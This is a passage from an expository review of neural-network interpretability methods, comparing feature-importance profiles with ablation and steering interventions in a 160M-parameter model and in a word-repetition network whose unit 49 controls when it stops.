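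An intervention can also overturn a reasonable guess. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) investigates why a model with 160 million parameters does worse than chance at choosing between names at one stage of its training. A direction in one layer distinguished names that had appeared before from new ones, and the researchers asked whether it caused the errors. If it did, removing it should have helped. Accuracy fell instead:

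| Multiple of the direction removed | 0 | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.230 |

Successful interventions can also mislead. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a strong push along one direction can override other mechanisms that normally contribute. If a model chooses a plural verb whenever either of two signals is strong, forcing one signal up produces a plural verb every time and makes the other signal seem unnecessary. Intervening only on the features at the top of a profile adds another bias, because it can't reveal that a feature at the bottom matters, so researchers should also test some low-importance features.

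Testing the whole profile would mean repeating this for every feature. For the 12 features of the relative-clause set, the researcher would choose a behavior for each, measure how much swapping the feature's value changes that behavior, and correlate the 12 effects with the 12 importances. With so few features, the rank correlation would have to be at least about 0.59 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Salfati compared variance with effect for unnamed directions, and Shafran and Geva measured effects without relating them to variance, so neither study has run this test.

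### Profiles and unit removal in a model of word repetition

In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) applied an MLEM and an intervention to the same network. Its encoder reads a word as a sequence of speech sounds, and its decoder has to produce the same sequence, so it is not a language model in the usual sense. The encoder and decoder are each a recurrent layer of 128 units. After training on the 30,000 most frequent English words, the network repeated all of the real words in the test set and 97 percent of the invented ones.

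For the MLEM, the researchers presented each of 39 speech sounds on its own and measured the distances between the encoder's vectors. Among consonants, *manner of articulation* (how the speaker obstructs the air, as in the stop /t/ or the fricative /s/) predicted larger distances than where in the mouth the obstruction is or whether the vocal cords vibrate. Among vowels, the most important feature was whether the sound is a diphthong, such as the vowel in "boy".

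They then set one unit at a time to zero and tested the network again. Most removals left the error rate below 20 percent, and removals in the encoder generally did more damage than removals in the decoder. Removing unit 49 raised the error rate to as much as 80 percent. Without it, the network stopped too early, which affected longer words most. In the intact network, errors became rarer toward the ends of words, but this pattern disappeared when unit 49 was removed.

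Neither analysis tests the other's result. The MLEM describes how the encoder separates single sounds. Unit 49 affects when the network stops speaking, which is not one of the listed phonetic features, so even a perfect profile of those features could not have revealed the unit's role. Removing the unit also doesn't show whether the network uses manner of articulation when it repeats a word.

An experiment could test whether the network uses the features its encoder represents. The sounds /t/ and /s/ differ in manner but have nearly the same place of articulation, and neither uses the vocal cords. A researcher could shift the encoder's vector for /t/ along the average direction from stops to fricatives and check whether the decoder produces /s/. To test place, the researcher could shift /t/ toward /p/. If the network uses both features equally well, both shifts should work, even though the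 shift for place is likely to be shorter.
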